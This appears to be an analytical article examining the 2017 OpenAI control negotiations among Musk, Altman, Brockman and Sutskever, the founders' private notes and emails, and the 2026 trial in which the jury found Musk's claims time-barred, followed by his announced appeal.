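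Brockman was not a rival for the job. Zilis had noted in August that he "100% doesn't want to run it". The exchange looks more like a contest between Musk and Altman in which Brockman and Sutskever held the deciding votes. TechCrunch describes it in roughly this way, while The Verge puts Musk and Altman on one side and the two technical founders on the other. Brockman and Sutskever credited Altman with being a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, but limits on Musk also improved Altman's own chances of leading the company. The argument about dictatorship applies to anyone with unchecked power, and the two founders did not explain how they would have limited Altman's control.

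They also criticized themselves, writing that they had not pushed on control because they thought "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared this to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. People rarely invent admissions like that, and it helps explain why a demand that was non-negotiable in August was no longer being pressed by mid-September. Money may still have mattered to them. Brockman asked in his journal during the talks what would take him to $1 billion, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that the real concern was Brockman's motives for wanting to share control, WIRED reported.

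### Musk's answer

The email ended with a request for all four founders to meet that day. OpenAI wrote in its timeline, "We rejected Elon's terms." That is a fair description of their response to the existing terms, but Brockman and Sutskever were asking to keep talking, and Musk ended the talks.

"Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," Musk wrote to his co-founders. He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would no longer fund it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. "Discussions are over," he wrote. In a second message, he said this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman replied only, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

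Musk complained about loyalty and didn't address the argument about control. His complaint had some merit, because he had donated the money and owned nothing in return. If the lab's technical leaders left to found a company, his donations would have paid for their head start. He said he would stop funding the lab, but the funding had already been on hold for weeks.

They disagreed about control, but that alone didn't have to end the talks that afternoon. Musk's distrust of Brockman and Sutskever made the break final. By then Altman had also "lost a lot of trust" in the pair, Zilis told Musk afterwards. She said he found their messages inconsistent and "childish at times", and planned to take ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them. Altman had also told her that Holden Karnofsky, a leader of the effective altruism movement, was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might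 offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

### From the break to Musk's exit

Returning to the nonprofit structure did not restore the funding. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge later cited an email from that September in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". In early October, Zilis passed on Musk's conditions: two more seats on the nonprofit's board, a non-solicit agreement and a promise not to leave, which Piedmont Exedra says was for two years. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted. OpenAI says they doubted that the nonprofit could raise enough money and worried that Musk would remain free to start a competitor.

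They had some reason to worry. That same month, Musk told a co-founder of Neuralink that he had "no problem" with Neuralink recruiting people from OpenAI. The request for extra seats also supports their concern. A nonprofit has no shares, so Musk couldn't have been seeking the seats to protect an investment, although he may have wanted more say over how the lab spent his gifts.

By OpenAI's account, Zilis said in October that a B-corp with Musk might still be possible in six to nine months, once tempers had cooled and Tesla had increased production of the Model 3. A few weeks later, Musk called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident because, he said, it could never have raised enough money. He now wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would then grow exponentially. The team did not want to work at Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever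 considered voting Musk off the board that autumn but decided against it.

The founders also considered an initial coin offering (ICO), a public sale of newly created cryptocurrency tokens. OpenAI says Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 that they should raise $10 billion this way. On 31 January he wrote that he would not support the ICO because everyone involved would lose their credibility. In the same email he warned, "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google."

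In this email, Musk named two possible paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and added "Perhaps both simultaneously". He wrote that expanding OpenAI would require far more donations and "highly credible people" on the board. If nothing changed, he would reduce his involvement to "near zero". OpenAI's timeline summarises the email as a warning of certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", which is not what Musk wrote.

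Musk made a stronger claim about Tesla later in the same exchange, after forwarding the discussion to Andrej Karpathy, who by then worked for him at Tesla. Karpathy replied that OpenAI was burning cash and that its open research might be helping Google for free. He said a for-profit could attract investors, but building a product would take time and attention away from research. He thought OpenAI's most promising option was to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla develop self-driving cars within two or three years, and the extra revenue would pay for AI research. Musk sent this to Brockman and Sutskever and told them Karpathy was right. He wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of success was small.

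Brockman had argued for expanding OpenAI instead. He told Musk there was some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", but wrote that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. Altman was already working on a new way to raise money.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. OpenAI says he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, while he worked on AI at Tesla. Brockman testified that Musk said there was no point in "the sheep" dictating safety if "the wolves" did not, according to eNCA's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial*. Musk never resumed his quarterly donations, but he kept paying for the office until 2020.

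In texts that month, Zilis asked Musk whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI to keep information flowing. He said yes and added that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. In a text quoted by The Verge, he wrote that OpenAI was unlikely to become "a serious force" if he concentrated on AI at Tesla.

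## What do Musk and OpenAI still dispute, and what did the trial decide?

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, six years after he left the board. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm with billions of dollars from Microsoft, and Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed the charity he had funded. Both sides used the 2017 talks as evidence. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not have to decide what the talks showed.

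### Two accounts of one negotiation

Musk says a majority of the shares was fair because he was supplying most of the money, and he told jurors he had intended his stake to shrink quickly as other investors came in. By mid-September he thought the founders had a deal, but then Brockman and Sutskever objected. "They had gone back on what they had agreed on previously," he testified, Bloomberg reported, and he came to believe that they wanted "as much shareholder ownership as possible". He told them to start their own company or stay with the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman answered that they were happy with the nonprofit. After leaving the board, he gave just under $10 million more, all of it in rent. He says he could accept a for-profit that served the charity, but not one that replaced it.

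OpenAI answers that all the founders wanted a for-profit, that Musk had one registered in Delaware, and that the plan failed only because the others refused him full control. OpenAI says that when he left, he said they had no chance of success but encouraged them to raise billions their own way. They did, and he objected in court only after founding a competitor, xAI, in 2023. At trial, the company argued that his lawsuit came from his failure to get unilateral control, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

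Much of this could be true at once, since Musk could have asked for too much power in September and still have been misled in November. OpenAI's "only" is too strong, because Altman wanted to be chief executive too and Musk had stopped trusting Brockman and Sutskever.

### Would Musk's control have been temporary?

In his board email of 13 September 2017, Musk predicted that he would soon lose his initial control as the board grew. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but was unwilling to sign a contract saying so, Bloomberg reported. So the two men largely agree on what Musk said, but differ on whether anyone should have relied on it.

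Altman was a defendant with an obvious interest in this point, but Musk's irritated reply to the "ironclad" demand in August supports Altman's account. Musk may have had an ordinary business reason, since an investor putting in most of the money might not want to give up control on a fixed date regardless of the company's condition. But he could have offered a different trigger, such as a funding target, and his email contained no binding trigger.

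Musk's remark about passing control to his children is weaker evidence than it sounds. By Altman's account, the co-founders had asked him, "If you have control, what happens when you die?" So he was giving an offhand answer to a hypothetical question, and shares normally pass to a person's heirs. Still, if he expected his control to lapse within a few years, he could easily have answered that there would probably be none left to inherit.

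### What kind of for-profit had he agreed to?

The notes of the founders' September 2017 call are the main evidence, and each side reads them selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote in a court filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI published that excerpt beside the longer passage, in which Musk asks how to move from the nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". The filing mentions that the founders discussed a for-profit arm, but it omits Musk's words about a B-corp or C-corp, which makes his plan to change the structure look like a demand to preserve the charity.

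The full notes are also hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony. He told the jury he had nothing against for-profit AI companies but objected to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". Yet in 2017 he himself asked how to make that transition. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt also got him to agree that a for-profit structure creates some safety risk, and that xAI has the same problem.

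OpenAI also overstates its case. Its post says Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", a nonprofit and a for-profit together. But on the call Musk preferred a new entity bound to the mission and said only that the nonprofit should survive "in some form", which could describe almost any arrangement. The post also credits Sutskever, not Musk, with the idea of tying the company to the mission, although Musk had called the company "essentially philanthropic" before Sutskever spoke.

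The notes leave open who would own the company and whether the lab's staff and technology would move into it. OpenAI decided both after Musk left. The judge in the case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, described the changes in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). In March 2019 the lab announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that capped what investors and employees could earn, and then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. In 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.

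| | Musk's plan, September 2017 | OpenAI LP, 2019 | OpenAI Group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | B-corp or ordinary company | Subsidiary with capped returns | Public benefit corporation |
| Who controls it | Musk, at first | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, by OpenAI's account |
| What the nonprofit gets | Survival "in some form" | A share of returns beyond a cap of more than $250 billion | Shares that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026 |

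On paper, both of OpenAI's companies left the nonprofit with more power than Musk's plan did. His lawyers' best reply was that this power is nominal. Steven Molo told the jury that the nonprofit had hired employees only a month before the trial and now mostly makes grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). He compared the defence's argument that the nonprofit is rich to a bank robber's plea that he left most of the money in the vault. This is a serious complaint about what OpenAI became, but nothing in the call notes would have stopped a company run by Musk from leaving the nonprofit with just as little real power.

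### Were the co-founders candid, and what did they want?

Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained in the lawsuit and call a diary. In September 2017, while the founders were still negotiating, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

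The terms did make a large financial difference to Brockman. With the 11.01% in Birchall's cap table, his stake would have been worth $1 billion at a company valuation of about $9.1 billion. If the four founders had split their combined shares equally, it would have reached $1 billion at about $4.7 billion. Both figures ignore later dilution. The "Honest Thoughts" email admitted that equity had distracted Brockman and Sutskever, but it didn't list "the economics" as a reason for rejecting Musk's terms.

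The argument about control could still have been sincere. Brockman put the loss of choice first in his private list too, and a smaller stake for Musk would have served both Brockman's principles and his finances, so the notes can't show which mattered more to him. The notes also don't support Musk's claim that the pair wanted as many shares as possible. Equal shares would have given each of them the same stake as Musk, and Birchall described the table that gave Musk 51.2% as the pair's own proposal.

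The entries of 6 November describe Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussing what to tell Musk, who wanted them to commit to the nonprofit. Altman said they should work out the B-corp if the other two would not be happy with the nonprofit. Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be content with the nonprofit. Brockman then recorded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

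Musk's filing presents that line as Brockman worrying about concealment. OpenAI replies that he was deciding not to make a false promise, and the surrounding text supports OpenAI's reading. In the next lines, Brockman drafts what they could truthfully tell Musk, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. They never accepted Musk's conditions for a commitment.

Other lines are harder to explain, such as Brockman's statement that "the true answer is that we want him out". He could not see them creating a for-profit without a nasty fight, and expected that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting one without him. This passage comes before his account of that day's meeting with Musk, so it reads as a forecast. According to his notes, they told Musk at the meeting that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and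 raise money there. Musk doubted anyone would give them $10 billion but encouraged them to try, and offered to let donors have any fancy title they liked, even at the expense of his own.

OpenAI says Musk and his staff knew about their preference for a B-corp. That is true of a B-corp that included Musk, which they had discussed with Zilis in October, but they seem to have kept their preference for one without him to themselves. OpenAI also reads Brockman's remark that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" as being about accepting Musk's terms and then breaking them. But Brockman also called it "pretty morally bankrupt" to "convert to a b-corp without him", and he didn't limit that to a case where they had first accepted Musk's terms.

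Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that they had been thinking about switching to a for-profit and that "Making the money for us sounds great and all", The Republic reported. In its January 2026 post, OpenAI responds at length to the 6 November entries but doesn't discuss this one or the question about $1 billion. In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that they would try their best to remain a nonprofit. This wasn't a promise, but Musk could hardly have guessed from it how attractive they found becoming a for-profit.

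Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also wondered whether OpenAI was being open with its donors. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI training hardware. Scott wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He was guessing about what donors knew. That August, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, and Musk didn't reply.

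Musk's lawyers put Brockman's stake at $30 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he confirmed an indirect one through Y Combinator, and Musk's lawyers pointed to his holdings of more than $1.65 billion in companies that do business with the lab. These sums show what the two men eventually stood to gain, but they are weak evidence of what motivated them in 2017, before the for-profit company existed.

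### The order that sent the case to trial

OpenAI (2025) asked the judge in October 2025 to rule for it without a trial. It argued that nobody had made Musk a false statement he could sue over, that he had no legal standing because his money had gone through intermediary charitable funds, and that he had sued too late. The judge refused in January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026), four claims against OpenAI went forward: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment.

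Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given Musk false assurances, Bloomberg Government reported. But at that stage a judge decides only whether there is a real factual dispute for trial, and must draw every reasonable inference in favour of the side resisting the motion, which was Musk. The judge's summary of 2017 therefore isn't a finding that his account was true. In it, she also mistakenly credited Musk with proposing during the 2017 talks that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Karpathy wrote those words in January 2018, and Musk endorsed them.

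### A verdict about dates

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the 2025 conversion undone. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment had been filed too late. The verdict did not cover the fraud claims, which would have tested the founders' candour most directly.

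The jury was advisory, so the judge had to decide the case. She immediately adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the case from the bench, including a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

The statute of limitations, or deadline for suing, was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The Ringer (2026) reverses the two periods, apparently by mistake. The website devtake gives the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two are exactly three and two years before Musk filed his federal case, and the third probably applies to the claim against Microsoft.

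Musk said he realised only in late 2022, when Microsoft's $10 billion deal became known, that his co-founders had breached the trust. The defence could point to a good deal that he had seen or said earlier:

- In August 2018, Altman sent him the draft terms for OpenAI LP.
- In March 2019, Altman sent him the draft announcement. Days later, after press coverage, Musk asked him to make clear that "I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI".
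- In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

All of these came before the earliest cut-off. Musk's side had a fair answer to part of this, since in January the judge had seen no evidence that Altman told Musk how high the profit cap was or that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved. But she and the jury evidently thought Musk had known enough, or should have.

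The verdict did not depend on who was right in 2017, because the same dates would have defeated Musk whether or not Brockman had deceived him. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to a later update to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). This makes doubtful the article's original suggestion that the jury had been persuaded by the argument that Musk himself proposed a for-profit under his control. Law360 reported that jurors also never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly himself by recruiting its staff for a rival.

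Even a ruling on the merits would have settled less about the negotiation than either side implied. The jury would have had to decide whether Musk's gifts carried specific conditions and whether OpenAI's restructuring broke them. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that no testimony or document showed any such conditions. The jury would have treated as background, at most, whether Musk would have given up control and whether his co-founders were right to fear an "AGI dictatorship". The judge repeatedly excluded evidence about AI safety. With the jury out of the room, she called the whole trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

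### The appeal

Musk attacked the ruling the same day. He said the judge and jury had decided only "a calendar technicality", and that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". The verdict did address only timing, so it doesn't support his claim that they stole a charity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf.

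Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested this would be difficult because the timing of his lawsuit was a question of fact, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings that have solid evidence behind them. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, also thought the odds were poor. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, he described the deadline as "usually a clear rule" that leaves little to appeal.

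After announcing the dismissal from the bench, Gonzalez Rogers promised a brief written ruling. If Musk won on appeal, he would get another chance to argue that OpenAI wronged him, most likely in a new trial, because the first one produced no findings on that question for a higher court to review.
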